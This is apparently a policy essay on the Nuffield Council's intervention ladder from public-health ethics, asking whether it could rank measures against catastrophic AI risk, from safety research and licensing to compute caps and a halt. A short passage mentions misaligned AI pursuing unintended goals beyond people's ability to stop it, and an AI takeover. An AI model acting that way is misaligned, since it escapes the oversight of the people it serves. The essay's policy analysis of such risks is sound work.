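# The Nuffield Council's intervention ladder as a model for ranking ways to reduce AI risk

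## The 2007 ladder and the AI decision it might guide

The intervention ladder ranks public-health measures by how much they interfere with people's choices. It has eight rungs, from the state doing nothing to the state removing choice altogether, and higher rungs need stronger justification. The ladder first appeared in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' report *Public health: ethical issues* (2007). It helps policymakers apply an older principle, that of the least restrictive alternative, under which they should choose the measure that restricts freedom least among those that achieve an aim. *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, a later paper in public-health ethics, describes the ladder as "influential" in that role. Governments and the Council itself have since redrawn it. The same device might help to sort the ways of reducing the risk of catastrophe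 from artificial intelligence, which range from more safety research to a halt in development.

The Nuffield Council is a British body that identifies and reports on ethical questions in biological and medical research. In 2007 the Medical Research Council, the Nuffield Foundation and the Wellcome Trust jointly funded it. It can advise governments and regulators but has no power over them. After a workshop in 2004, it set up a working party on public health in January 2006, led by Lord Krebs, then Principal of Jesus College, Oxford. The ten other members came from medicine, law, philosophy, health economics and social policy. They met nine times in 18 months, read 112 responses to a public consultation, and heard from people with sharply opposing views, including British American Tobacco's head of science and the director of a network of vaccine sceptics.

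Over the previous twenty years, bioethics had built up a large literature on individual patients, covering end-of-life decisions, abortion and consent to medical research. The working party thought the resulting frameworks were of limited use for policies that affect a whole population at once, such as adding fluoride to the water supply. Nobody can ask each resident of a city to consent to fluoridation, and if everyone's consent were required, one refusal would block it for everyone else.

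### What stewardship asks of the state

The ladder is based on a theory of what the state is for. The working party began with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to interfere with a person mainly to prevent harm to others. That principle is enough to justify quarantine but gives little help with a diet that harms only the eater. A strict liberal would prefer measures that only inform people, but these often fail. British campaigns urged people for years to wear seat belts, but nearly everyone began doing so only after the law required it.

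The Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed the stewardship model, in which a liberal state has a duty to look after the important needs of its people, individually and as a population. A stewardship state tries to reduce the risks of ill health that people impose on each other. It regulates for clean air and water, safe food and decent housing, gives special attention to children and other vulnerable people, and ensures access to medical care. It helps people overcome addictions, where a strict liberal state would only advise them. It also makes healthy living easy and works to narrow unfair gaps in health between groups.

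These duties come with limits. The state should not try to coerce adults into leading healthy lives. It should minimize measures that lack either individual consent or a proper democratic mandate, and those that people find unduly intrusive and at odds with important personal values. The working party did not rank the duties or the limits, even after four case studies (infectious disease, obesity, alcohol and tobacco, and fluoridation). When they conflict, it advised choosing the policy that achieves the social goal while minimizing significant losses of individual freedom. Following that advice requires a way to compare losses of freedom, and the ladder is the working party's attempt to provide one.

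### The eight rungs

Each rung is a type of measure, not a single policy. From the bottom up, with the working party's own examples:

1. Do nothing, or simply monitor the situation. Collecting anonymous data on trends in infectious disease sits near this end.
2. Provide information, for instance through campaigns that encourage people to walk more or to eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day.
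3. Enable choice. The state offers a "stop smoking" programme, builds cycle lanes or gives out free fruit in schools.
4. Guide choice by changing the default. A restaurant that used to serve chips as the standard side dish serves something healthier, and customers who want chips ask for them.
5. Guide choice through incentives, such as a tax break on bicycles that people use to travel to work.
6. Guide choice through disincentives: taxes on cigarettes, charges for driving into the inner city, fewer parking spaces.
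7. Restrict choice. Regulators take unhealthy ingredients out of food, or unhealthy foods out of shops and restaurants.
8. Eliminate choice, as with the compulsory isolation of patients with infectious diseases.

The first five rungs leave everyone with every option they had before. The sixth makes some options more expensive, and only the last two take options away. The ranking also considers the freedom of companies, since the working party described the top of the ladder as law that restricts the liberties of individuals, the whole population or specific industries. An AI ladder would need to consider companies too, because most of its measures would bind a handful of firms.

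The working party offered the ladder as a way to compare alternatives by how intrusive they are and how acceptable the public is likely to find them, not as a way to judge a single measure alone. The higher a policy's rung, the more justification it needs. That justification has to come from evidence that the measure will work, from its costs, and from a judgement of proportionality, which asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the means will achieve it and whether anything less intrusive would do.

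The working party also warned against treating "do nothing", the bottom rung, as a neutral starting point that needs no defence, because a decision not to act is itself a value judgement and can lead to deaths. Krebs's foreword gives an example. In the 1930s about 2,000 people a year died of bovine tuberculosis, which they caught largely from raw milk, but Parliament decided that the risk did not warrant a law on pasteurisation. A bill did not come before it until 1949. In the meantime people remained free to buy raw milk, so by the ladder's measure Parliament had chosen the least intrusive option. In its short guide to the report, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that both action and inaction require justification.

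### A risk that nobody agreed to

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI models. Several aim to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. The worries include misuse, such as using AI to help make biological weapons, and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop it.

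The companies acknowledge the danger. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Lawyers write such lists to be exhaustive, so the passage is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it is much better evidence that the company considers one possible and is going ahead. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given 10% to 20% for extinction through AI (Axios, 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). These are personal judgements,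 not based on any agreed method.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI developers to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He points out that the comparison is loose, since AI might do enormous good and nobody knows the true probability of disaster. But the taxi driver asks the passengers, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his products may put at risk.

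In medicine, informed consent means that any patient can refuse. If everyone on Earth had that right over AI, a single refusal would stop the technology, and the same rule would stop every other large engineering project. With any weaker right, some people would bear the risk without having consented. Häggström therefore looks to collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but he observes that neither condition holds.

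Krebs's working party had taken a similar approach to fluoride, replacing individual consent with open, democratic decisions. But it thought such decisions were enough only where a measure carries no substantial health risk, and it still required individual consent for potentially harmful medical procedures. By that reasoning, even a vote would be a weak justification for risking everyone's life.

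If consent is not enough on its own, other conditions are needed, such as a ceiling on the risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has set his own at 2%, because humanity faces many other threats and advanced AI might save us from them. Häggström warns against applying a figure like that to one product at a time, since the risks add up over successive releases. If each release independently carries a 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them is 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49%.

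The ladder is relevant because of a different condition, the necessity condition, which says that a developer or a government may impose a risk of catastrophe through AI only if no less risky option would secure the same benefits. This adapts the public-health demand for the least intrusive effective measure, replacing intrusion with risk. An option can fall below a risk ceiling and still fail the necessity condition. Someone who tolerates a 2% risk should still object if another option would secure the same benefits at a risk of 0.5%. The least risky option might still be too dangerous to take, so the condition can rule options out but cannot by itself make one acceptable.

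Whether a slower option offers "the same benefits" depends on how those benefits are defined. One argument for pressing on is that superintelligent AI could neutralise nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, traced six such chains to five speakers. If the benefit is protection from those threats this century, a slower and more careful programme might also deliver it. But if it is protection within five years, every slower option fails by definition, and the condition no longer constrains anyone who wants to move fast. The philosophical essay *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) concludes that there is not enough reason to think such a problem-solving system is near to justify worsening known harms like climate change for its sake.

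### The options to be ranked

The options start with research on making AI systems safe and rules that require developers to test their models and publish safety plans. The next options are licensing, which requires developers to get official permission to train or release a model, and a compute cap, which is a legal or agreed limit on the computing power that may go into a model. Pacing goes further by deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, as does a pause or halt, which stops some or all frontier development for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met.

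Several of these measures depend on "compute", the field's word for computing power. A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. As of January 2025, most AI-specific legal thresholds were based on training compute, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), although a bill that California's governor vetoed had also set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Regulators care about how dangerous the model will be, and they use compute or training costs as a stand-in because those can be counted.

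People who disagree about nearly everything else on this list tend to argue in the ladder's terms. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wants society to "intervene as surgically as possible", with a mix of voluntary steps by companies and binding rules from governments. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in light rules, but public-health ethicists use the same principle of choosing the least restrictive measure that works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an international halt and calls it "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risk that misaligned AI takes over. This applies the same principle, since it implies that every milder measure would fail, and the disagreement is over which measures work.

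Lawyers have drawn the same link between precaution and the use of economical methods. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which makes a legal case for regulating AI, cites the European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, from which the Nuffield working party took its account of proportionality. It also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks governments may act against a possible catastrophe before the evidence is conclusive but should choose the least costly methods.

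Krebs and his colleagues designed the 2007 ladder for public health measures, such as those involving milk, cigarettes and quarantine, and ranked them by how much freedom they take away. The necessity condition, however, concerns risk. Would ranking the AI options, from safety research to halting AI development, help anyone find the least risky one that still works?

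## How the ladder is used to choose a measure

The ladder alone is not enough to choose a measure. It only ranks options by how much they interfere with people, so anyone who followed only the ranking would always choose the bottom rung, which is to do nothing. To choose a higher rung, a user needs a goal and some idea of which measures would achieve it. In the 2007 report, both come from the requirement of proportionality, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics divides into tests of balancing, suitability and necessity. The ladder helps with the necessity test but very little with the other two.

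### The three tests

In the balancing test, officials judge whether the aim is important enough to permit a given kind of measure. *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means* gives the example of isolating someone for days over a common cold, which would fail because colds are cheap to treat and pose little risk to public health. Krebs's working party compared seat belts with cycle helmets. A seat-belt law restricts people slightly and obviously protects them. A helmet law would also protect cyclists, but the working party thought it would be a nuisance and have some cost. Both laws order people to wear something, so they belong on the same rung, and the ladder cannot show why one passes more easily than the other. Balancing requires a sense of how large a loss is, and the ladder only ranks measures. Because higher rungs need stronger justification, officials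 can tell that they need a better case for isolation than for a leaflet, but they still have to judge whether their case is good enough.

In the suitability test, officials estimate how far a measure would achieve the aim. The working party distinguished between whether a measure can work, for instance in a research setting, and whether it does work where people will use it. Stricter measures often achieve more, but a measure's height on the ladder is not evidence that it will, so each measure's effectiveness has to be assessed separately.

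The necessity test applies when more than one measure would achieve the aim. Officials should then choose the one that intrudes least on the people or communities concerned "while still achieving adequate effectiveness". The ladder is useful here because the test compares measures, and a ranking can support only comparisons. But officials can use it only after the suitability test, which identifies the measures to compare.

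### Two readings of "least restrictive"

*Snakes and Ladders* (Dawson, 2016) traces the idea to American mental-health law. One source of its public-health form is *Public Health Ethics* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002), which lists necessity and least infringement among five conditions for overriding values such as liberty. Later writers have read the idea in two ways. Dawson uses the legal scholar Larry Gostin and the public-health ethicist Ross Upshur to represent these readings, and rejects both.

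Writing about pandemic influenza in 2005, Gostin argued that officials should first set the health objective, then choose the least intrusive of the measures that can best achieve it. They do not have to accept "less-than-optimal interventions". They can make this choice before trying any of the measures.

Upshur's 2002 version says that "more coercive methods should be employed only when less coercive methods have failed", so education and discussion come before prohibition, regulation or detention. The NCCHPP's *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework* (2016), from a Canadian centre for public-health policy, notes that Upshur did not mean the framework to cover screening and prevention programmes or health promotion. That excludes many of the examples on the lower rungs of the Nuffield ladder, such as campaigns to get people to walk more.

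How strictly the sequence applies depends on what counts as failure of a milder measure. Childress and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever proposes coercion, but in many contexts they would accept a good-faith belief, backed by reasons, that the milder measure would fail, without requiring a trial. This brings the sequence much closer to Gostin's version, since evidence from elsewhere can show that education would fail. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, object to the burden itself. In a dispute over bans on trans fats, David Resnik argued that education and labelling might work just as well and that a ban should wait for more evidence. Allen and Selgelid think this argument needs evidence too, because it is easy to say that a leaflet might be enough, and waiting to find out also does harm.

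A government may face an emergency without ever having properly tried the mild measures. Upshur's rule, taken literally, would forbid it to use compulsion. The paper *Cause for coercion* more sensibly concludes that past neglect should not rule out coercion now, but that the government remains accountable for having made it necessary.

Both readings have some support in the 2007 report. On seat belts, the working party thought it reasonable to try information first and turn to a more invasive policy when that failed, which is close to Upshur's reading. But its necessity test doesn't require trying anything first, and it describes a stewardship state as one that seeks the least intrusive way to achieve its goals. Gostin's reading fits the text better, since the working party refers readers of the ladder back to the three tests.

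### The rule, written out

On that reading, the choice follows a short rule. Let I(m) stand for the intrusiveness of a measure m and E(m) for its effectiveness. Let T be the effectiveness threshold, meaning the level of success a measure must reach to count as working. Then:

Choose the measure m with the lowest I(m) among those for which E(m) ≥ T.

The ladder ranks measures by intrusiveness, I. Only the order matters, so there is no need to estimate how many times more intrusive a ban is than a tax. E comes from evidence about suitability. The threshold T comes from the aim and can't be derived from the ladder or the evidence.

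Raising the threshold T can only remove candidates, so a more ambitious aim either moves the choice up the ladder or leaves it where it is. If no measure meets T, officials must accept a lower aim or find new measures. The rule also does not count anything a measure achieves beyond T, so it selects a measure that only just qualifies over one higher on the ladder that achieves twice as much.

The working party lists the balancing test first, but officials have to return to it after picking a measure, because only then do they know how much freedom achieving the aim would take away. Isolation might be the mildest way to prevent 60% of colds and still be disproportionate. The rule also leaves out money, and two measures on the same rung can have very different prices. The working party would probably have disliked seeing its advice in symbols, since it insisted that the ladder is "not a formulaic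 device" and that proportionality comes down to judgement, but writing the rule out makes it obvious how much the choice depends on T.

Writers on necessity set that threshold differently. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who would let a milder alternative replace a criminal law only if it were "equally effective". Nancy Kass, a co-author of the 2002 framework, proposed a looser version in 2001, in which officials should take the less burdensome option as long as it does not significantly reduce the benefits. The Nuffield wording, "adequate effectiveness", is looser again. Gostin's "best" is the strictest if it means the most effective measure available, because usually only one measure meets that standard, which leaves no choice to make.

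Allen and Selgelid show the limits of a necessity test that compares only equally effective measures. In their hypothetical case, education produces 10 units of benefit for 1 unit of moral cost, and quarantine produces 20 units for 10. Education has a much better ratio of benefit to moral cost, but the test cannot choose between the two because they are not equally effective. A threshold for benefit makes the choice possible. If the threshold is 10 units, both measures qualify and education is preferred for its lower moral cost. If it is 15, only quarantine qualifies. Someone must first decide how much benefit is enough.

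### An outbreak with invented numbers

Suppose an infectious disease is spreading and officials are considering four measures. The percentages below are invented. The rungs follow the 2007 ladder and its infectious disease version in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, which classes subsidised tests as incentives.

| Measure | Rung | Transmission prevented |
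|---|---|---|
| Information campaign | 2 (information) | 10% |
| Paid sick leave with free tests | 5 (incentives) | 35% |
| Compulsory isolation of cases | 8 (eliminate choice) | 60% |
| Stay-at-home order for everyone | 8 (eliminate choice) | 75% |

The last two measures share a rung, so the ladder alone does not show which is more intrusive. The example treats the stay-at-home order as the more intrusive one because it confines healthy people as well as infected people.

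With a threshold of 30%, the mildest measure that qualifies is paid leave with free tests. At 50%, it is compulsory isolation. At 70%, only the stay-at-home order qualifies.

The result also depends on the ranking. The infectious-disease version of the ladder puts limits on access to public spaces one rung below compulsory isolation. If officials classed a stay-at-home order as such a limit, it would rank as milder than isolation and also be more effective, so the rule would not choose isolation at any threshold.

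Three officials could agree on every figure in the table and still choose three different measures, because they disagree about how much transmission to tolerate. Similarly, Amodei and the proposers of an international halt may disagree about how much AI risk to tolerate, as well as about what milder measures would achieve. Someone who wants the risk of an AI takeover close to zero will need a stricter measure than someone who would settle for halving it, even if both believe the same forecasts.

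A case from the Covid-19 pandemic shows how much the threshold matters. In *Spoonful of honey or a gallon of vinegar?*, Bradfield and Giubilini (2021) drew up an intervention ladder for vaccinating front-line health workers. It rises from no intervention through education, forms on which staff must explain a refusal, loss of perks, redeployment away from patients, suspension, and fines or dismissal, to vaccination by force. They cite studies in which illness and death from influenza fell significantly among elderly inpatients when only half the staff had the flu vaccine. An official aiming for half might have managed with the lower rungs. But Bradfield and Giubilini considered the goal of reaching nearly 100% quickly, and at hospitals with flu vaccination targets that high, refusal forms had done far worse than mandates. They settled on redeploying staff who refused, then putting them on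 leave, and eventually suspending them.

Like Upshur, they describe the ladder as requiring milder measures to prove ineffective before stricter ones are used. In practice they relied on the influenza record and did not ask hospitals to wait until education had failed with the new vaccine. They also criticise the principle because it ignores a measure's chance of success and the harm that delay can do.

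### Combining measures

Officials can also combine measures instead of choosing one for each threshold. Suppose the effects in the outbreak example are independent, meaning that each measure prevents its stated share of whatever transmission the others leave. Information leaves 90% of transmission, paid leave with tests leaves 65% of that, and isolation leaves 40% of what remains. Together they leave 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.234 of transmission, so they prevent about 77%. That is slightly more than the stay-at-home order prevents, and healthy people can still leave their homes. With a threshold of 70%, the order no longer passes the necessity test.

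Combining measures can also help lower on the ladder. With a threshold of 40%, the best single measure is compulsory isolation, because paid leave prevents only 35%. But information and paid leave together prevent about 41.5% without compulsion.

Independence is a strong assumption. Paid leave may keep at home many of the same people that an isolation order would confine. If isolation would have prevented all the transmission that paid leave prevents, the three measures together prevent only 64%, and the stay-at-home order is necessary again at a threshold of 70%. The measures could also reinforce each other, because officials can isolate only the cases they find and free tests help find them, so the true figure might be above 77%. Officials would need evidence about the measures combined, which they are less likely to have than evidence about each one.

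Allen and Selgelid worry that the necessity condition, as Childress and colleagues state it, might allow only the least infringing measure and so rule out combinations. They think it should apply only when choosing between measures that serve the same narrow purpose. Quarantine prevents spread while extra medicines reduce the harm to people already ill, and a government may have good reason to do both. The simplest way to fix the selection rule is to add combinations to the list of candidates. Four measures give 15 possible packages, including each measure on its own. The ladder does not rank packages. It is reasonable to treat a package as at least as intrusive as its strictest part, but whether several mild measures together can be more intrusive than one strict measure is a matter of judgement.

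Combining measures also changes the result of Upshur's sequence. Suppose the threshold is 40% and officials start with an information campaign, which falls short. If they drop the campaign when they introduce paid leave, they reach 35%, fall short again, and move on to isolation. If they keep the campaign running, they reach 41.5% and can stop. So a step-by-step approach should add measures rather than replace them, unless they interfere with each other.

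### A mild measure that did harm

Unlike the measures in the outbreak example, which all do at least some good, real ones can make the problem worse, even at the mild end of the ladder. The working party's example is Bike Ed, an Australian programme that taught schoolchildren to cycle safely. A 1998 study found that children who had taken the course had a higher risk of injury overall, and that among boys the risk had doubled. The effect was worst among younger children, those whose parents had less education, and those with no other cyclist in the family. The working party thought the training had probably made children or their parents more confident, so the children took more risks.

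This was a case-control study, which compares injured and uninjured children after the fact, so some other difference between children who did and did not take the course could explain part of the result. Not all cycling lessons do harm. *An Intervention to Reduce Bicycle Injuries among Middle School Students*, a study in rural China, found significantly fewer injuries among seventh-graders who took part in a school safety programme than in a control group.

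A cycling course such as Bike Ed belongs on one of the lowest rungs, because it informs children or teaches them a skill and takes nothing away. An official who read a low rung as a sign of safety would have adopted Bike Ed without checking whether it worked. The case also weakens the argument for always trying the mildest measure first, which is attractive partly because a failed attempt seems to waste only time. Bike Ed has a negative E in the selection rule and fails any threshold above zero, but officials can know that only if someone counts the injuries.

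The working party concluded that whoever introduces such a measure has a duty to monitor its effects. Such monitoring is still not routine for cycling lessons. In *Evaluation of a Curriculum‐Based Elementary School BikeSafe Program*, Witte, Brady and colleagues (2026) assessed off-bicycle safety lessons at nine schools in Miami-Dade County by testing pupils before and after the course. Test scores are much easier to collect than injury records, but higher scores would not have revealed the problem in Australia.

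## How governments and the Council have used and redrawn the ladder

In November 2010 the British coalition government printed the intervention ladder in *Healthy Lives, Healthy People*, a White Paper on its plans for public health in England. Ministers used the diagram to show that they had options between heavy intrusion and a hands-off approach. They would "aim to use the least intrusive approach necessary to achieve the desired effect", which is close to the necessity test. That test needs a threshold, but the White Paper set none for obesity. In *Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?*, Theis and White (2021) reviewed the 14 strategies that governments had published since 1992, and the White Paper was one of only two without any target for reducing obesity.

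The two Cambridge researchers counted 37 obesity policies in the White Paper. Fifteen enabled choice, three gave information, two offered non-financial incentives, and one monitored the problem. The other 16, such as guidance and staff training, did not fit on any rung. None changed a default, imposed a tax or restricted choice.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2010) welcomed the White Paper, but its director, Hugh Whittall, added that the harm done by heavy drinking obliged the government to take tougher measures. In a statement the following July, headed *Intervention ladder informs Lords behaviour change report*, Whittall said more bluntly that evaluation "cannot always start at the bottom" and that, depending on the evidence, a government might need stronger measures from the outset. This position is much closer to Gostin's reading of the least restrictive alternative than to Upshur's,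 which has officials try the milder measure first.

### Voluntary deals with industry

By then the government had put its mild approach into practice through the Public Health Responsibility Deal, launched in March 2011, under which companies, charities and public bodies signed voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Critics objected that ministers were relying on industry's goodwill because they preferred not to regulate. The BMJ reported that members of the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, which had been examining the government's behaviour-change policies, concluded that such agreements had major failings and were not a proportionate response to obesity.

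The peers did not blame the ladder for this, and used it themselves to illustrate their conclusion that changing a population's behaviour takes a range of measures, including some regulation. Ministers and their critics therefore drew opposite lessons from the same diagram. The rule also requires showing that the chosen measure works, which is harder than borrowing the phrase "least intrusive".

The Deal's effect looks small, at least for physical activity. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Getting England to be more physically active*, sorted the 22 actions that four of its pledges offered to signatories. Nine provided information, eight enabled choice, four used incentives and one changed a default. None was higher on the ladder than these. The researchers then read the signatories' plans to judge what they would have done anyway, and attributed only 15% of the listed actions to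 the Deal. That figure rests on judgement, but the researchers took the organisations' statements at face value, which if anything made the Deal look more effective. Progress reports were mostly unavailable, so it was hard to tell how much the signatories had delivered. Of the 107 organisations that signed the pledge on community activity, none chose to open its facilities at weekends.

The philosopher Thomas Baldwin proposed a second ladder, for business, to the Lords inquiry. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Behaviour Change* (2011) quotes him at length. He argued that companies are not rational agents in the way people are, so a liberal society has no objection in principle to restricting them. Companies can still demand that regulation be effective, well-motivated and fair, and can ask the state to try voluntary codes first if these could achieve the same ends. Baldwin's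 ladder therefore starts with voluntary codes, for practical reasons, and rises to restrictive formal regulation. The committee agreed that different considerations apply to companies and to individuals.

By Baldwin's reasoning, the Responsibility Deal might have been a fair place to start, but once it was failing, ministers needed much less justification to impose stricter measures on companies than to restrict individuals. The 2007 ladder did not distinguish between companies and individuals in this way.

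### Sorting thirty years of obesity policy

The White Paper was not unusual in staying on the lower rungs of the ladder. Theis and White found 689 separate policies in the 14 strategies, which came from four governments between 1992 and 2020. One researcher classified each policy using the Nuffield ladder, and a second checked a tenth of them. More than half, 386, did not fit on the ladder because they set up institutions, trained professionals, funded research, evaluated programmes or issued guidance. The table shows which rungs the other 303 were on.

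| Rung | Policies | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor | 16 | 5% |
| 2. Provide information | 81 | 27% |
| 3. Enable choice | 140 | 46% |
| 4. Change the default | 21 | 7% |
| 5. Incentives | 22 | 7% |
| 6. Disincentives | 5 | 2% |
| 7. Restrict choice | 18 | 6% |
| 8. Eliminate choice | 0 | 0% |

Nearly four in five of these policies are on the bottom three rungs. Later strategies used somewhat higher rungs, and the 2018 and 2020 strategies had the largest shares of restrictions, such as bans on price promotions for unhealthy food. Meanwhile, the adult obesity rate in England doubled from 15% in 1993 to 30% in 2024, according to a King's Fund analysis reported on the website of the Association of Directors of Public Health.

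The study can't show that mild measures don't work, because Theis and White counted what governments proposed and did not check what they carried out. Ministers proposed compulsory calorie labels on menus in 2018, for instance, and again in 2020, without having introduced them in between. Only 9% of the policies came with a cost or a budget, and 29% had none of the seven features that the researchers considered necessary for delivery, such as a responsible body and a time frame. Some mild measures may have failed because nobody delivered them properly. The count also gives a leaflet the same weight as the tax on sugary drinks.

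The systematic review *The impact of interventions to promote healthier ready‐to‐eat meals* similarly found that most measures studied in food outlets were on the ladder's lower rungs, and that these seemed less effective and less equitable than stricter ones. It found very little evidence about anything above "enable choice", so the case for going higher rests more on the weak results of mild measures than on evidence that strict ones work.

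Sorting policies by rung also involves judgement. Theis and White note that compulsory menu labelling could count as information because it tells customers what they are eating, as an incentive because it encourages restaurants to change their recipes, or as a restriction because restaurants can no longer choose whether to label. A Canadian study, *Assessing support for mental health policies among policy influencers*, needed its own codebook because published interpretations of the rungs conflicted. Its coders considered only the general public's freedom and ignored effects on industry and government, an approach that would class menu labelling as information. A licensing rule for AI developers would be similarly hard to classify, since it restricts a few companies heavily and may leave the public's choices almost unchanged.

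### Ranking encouragement to donate

In 2011 the Council took up a question for which lost freedom was the wrong measure. A working party chaired by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern considered how far a society may go in encouraging people to give blood, organs, eggs or sperm, or to volunteer for early drug trials. The result, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human bodies*, contains a new ladder with six rungs. From the bottom up, these are:

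1. Information about the need for donations.
2. Recognition and thanks for people who donate.
3. Removing barriers, for example by refunding travel costs or lost earnings.
4. An extra prompt, such as a small token, for people already inclined to give.
5. Benefits in kind, closely tied to the donation, for people who would not otherwise have considered it. Medical schools, for example, cover the cremation of people who leave them their bodies.
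6. Payments that leave the donor better off.

No rung on this ladder takes an option away from anyone. Financial incentives are in the middle of the 2007 ladder, below taxes and bans, but at the top of this one, because each rung is further from altruism than the one below it. Strathern's working party valued altruism as an expression of solidarity, the idea that people provide for each other's medical needs together. Some people also believe that paying for an organ misvalues the body, while others strongly disagree.

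The working party saw no ethical difference among the first four rungs, which all help or encourage people who already want to give, so the choice between them depends only on what is needed and what works. The significant step is from the fourth rung to the fifth, where the reward alone is meant to be enough to prompt a donation. From the fifth rung up, officials have to examine the donor's welfare, the effects on people close to the donor, the threat to the common good, the responsibilities of the health professionals involved, and the strength of the evidence on all of these. The working party said the ladder runs from ethically straightforward actions to more complex ones, not from ethical to unethical.

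For living kidney donors, the Council recommended staying on the third rung, with full refunds but no reward, because payment might erode unpaid donation in Britain and undermine other countries' efforts to stop illegal organ sales, without necessarily bringing in many more donors. It admitted that the evidence had serious gaps and put the burden of proof on those who wanted change. Yet it recommended a trial of paying funeral expenses for people who join the organ donor register and later become donors, although this, like paying kidney donors, could count as a top-rung incentive. The funeral payment could not physically harm the dead donor, and relatives could decline it.

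### The pandemic version

Ten years after the original report, *Public health ten years on*, a blog post on the Council's website, said that the ladder "may need more rungs" and more argument about where they belong. The Council redrew the ladder for COVID-19 in May 2022, in *Responding to public health threats*, with seven rungs, one fewer than the original. From bottom to top, the rungs are doing nothing, active monitoring, providing information, making safer behaviour easier, presenting safer behaviour as the social norm, restricting choice and removing choice.

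The 2007 ladder put doing nothing and monitoring on the same rung. Separating them makes sense in a pandemic, because surveillance that detects a new variant takes effort and informs every other decision. The guidance calls doing nothing "an active choice", repeating the 2007 warning.

The 2022 guidance drops the rungs for incentives and disincentives. It mentions incentives only as something that may raise further ethical questions once officials have chosen a measure. Financial help for infected people who cannot afford to stay at home now counts as making safer behaviour easier, as does access to tests. This resembles the third rung of the donation ladder, and the Council says it drew on both earlier versions. In 2007 "default" meant what a customer gets without asking, but in 2022 it means persuasive messages that present protecting others as normal.

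The top rung now includes compulsory masks in enclosed public places alongside stay-at-home orders and bans on visiting care homes, although almost anyone would find a mask less restrictive than being confined at home. According to the guidance, a measure meant to restrict choice, which might include requiring vaccination for certain jobs, may remove choice in practice.

The Council tells decision makers that the most effective policy probably combines measures from several rungs. It says they should weigh the harm and who suffers it, including any damage the measures themselves do to schools or businesses, for example. They should also weigh the certainty of the evidence, the intrusiveness of each measure and the views of those affected. Officials may consider whether businesses or charities offer a less intrusive solution, but the state has to monitor whether it works. The Responsibility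 Deal would have struggled to meet that condition because most of its progress reports were missing.

In 2022 the Council still ranked measures by intrusiveness but changed the rungs to suit an infectious disease. In 2011 it had also changed what the ladder ranked measures by, because paying for a kidney threatens something other than freedom of choice. Anyone drawing a ladder for a new field should therefore first ask what its measures put at stake, and then choose the rungs.

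### Australia's protest bans

Wood (2023), in *The Right to Protest During a Pandemic*, also used the original ladder to examine pandemic restrictions in Australia, which has no national human rights act. Stay-at-home orders there did not list protest as a permitted activity, so the general bans on mass gatherings covered it. Wood put the loss of the right to protest on the top rung, the elimination of choice, and then applied the three tests of proportionality.

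The public-health argument is that the bans pass all three tests. They pass the balancing test because a pandemic is serious enough and the bans protect other people. They are suitable because crowds spread an airborne virus, and protests may spread it more than most gatherings because people shout and chant, and tear gas makes them cough and take off their masks. They are necessary because campaigners could move online or wait, and people could otherwise carry on with their lives.

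Human rights advocates answer that officials overlooked the milder option of allowing small outdoor protests with masks. Wood cites evidence that small protests may have had only a minor effect on case numbers. Some causes also could not wait. In the first year of the pandemic, Australia recorded 153 COVID-19 cases and no COVID-19 deaths among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, while 15 of them died in police or prison custody in 2020–21. Officials nevertheless condemned the Black Lives Matter marches against such deaths as a danger to health. Wood concludes that a temporary ban could have been justified early on, when little was known about the virus, but a prolonged one could not.

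Wood partly blames the Nuffield framework for the case in favour of the bans, calling its treatment of liberty reductive. Some of that blame seems misplaced, because the necessity test rules out a total ban if officials list restricted protests as an option and the evidence shows that these would control infection well enough. Wood's other complaint, that the ladder ignores why people want to gather, is harder to answer. The ladder ranks a ban on football crowds and a ban on political marches as equally intrusive.

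## Objections to ranking measures by lost freedom

Wood's complaint about football crowds and political marches is part of a longer dispute over whether measures should be ranked by lost freedom. Philosophers have criticised the ladder on this point since at least 2015. Dawson went furthest, concluding in 2016 that only a libertarian, who values nothing but liberty, should find it useful.

### One value or several

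The stewardship model asks a state to care about several values, including health, fairness between groups, the protection of children and freedom. Dawson accepts this for the sake of argument but thinks the ladder does not fit it. The working party asks for stronger justification at each higher rung, which makes freedom the value to protect. A few lines later it tells officials to weigh the loss of freedom against health, social and economic benefits, which makes freedom one consideration among many. Dawson cannot see how both could be right. He thinks the Council should either keep its several values and drop the ladder, or keep the ladder and admit that freedom comes first.

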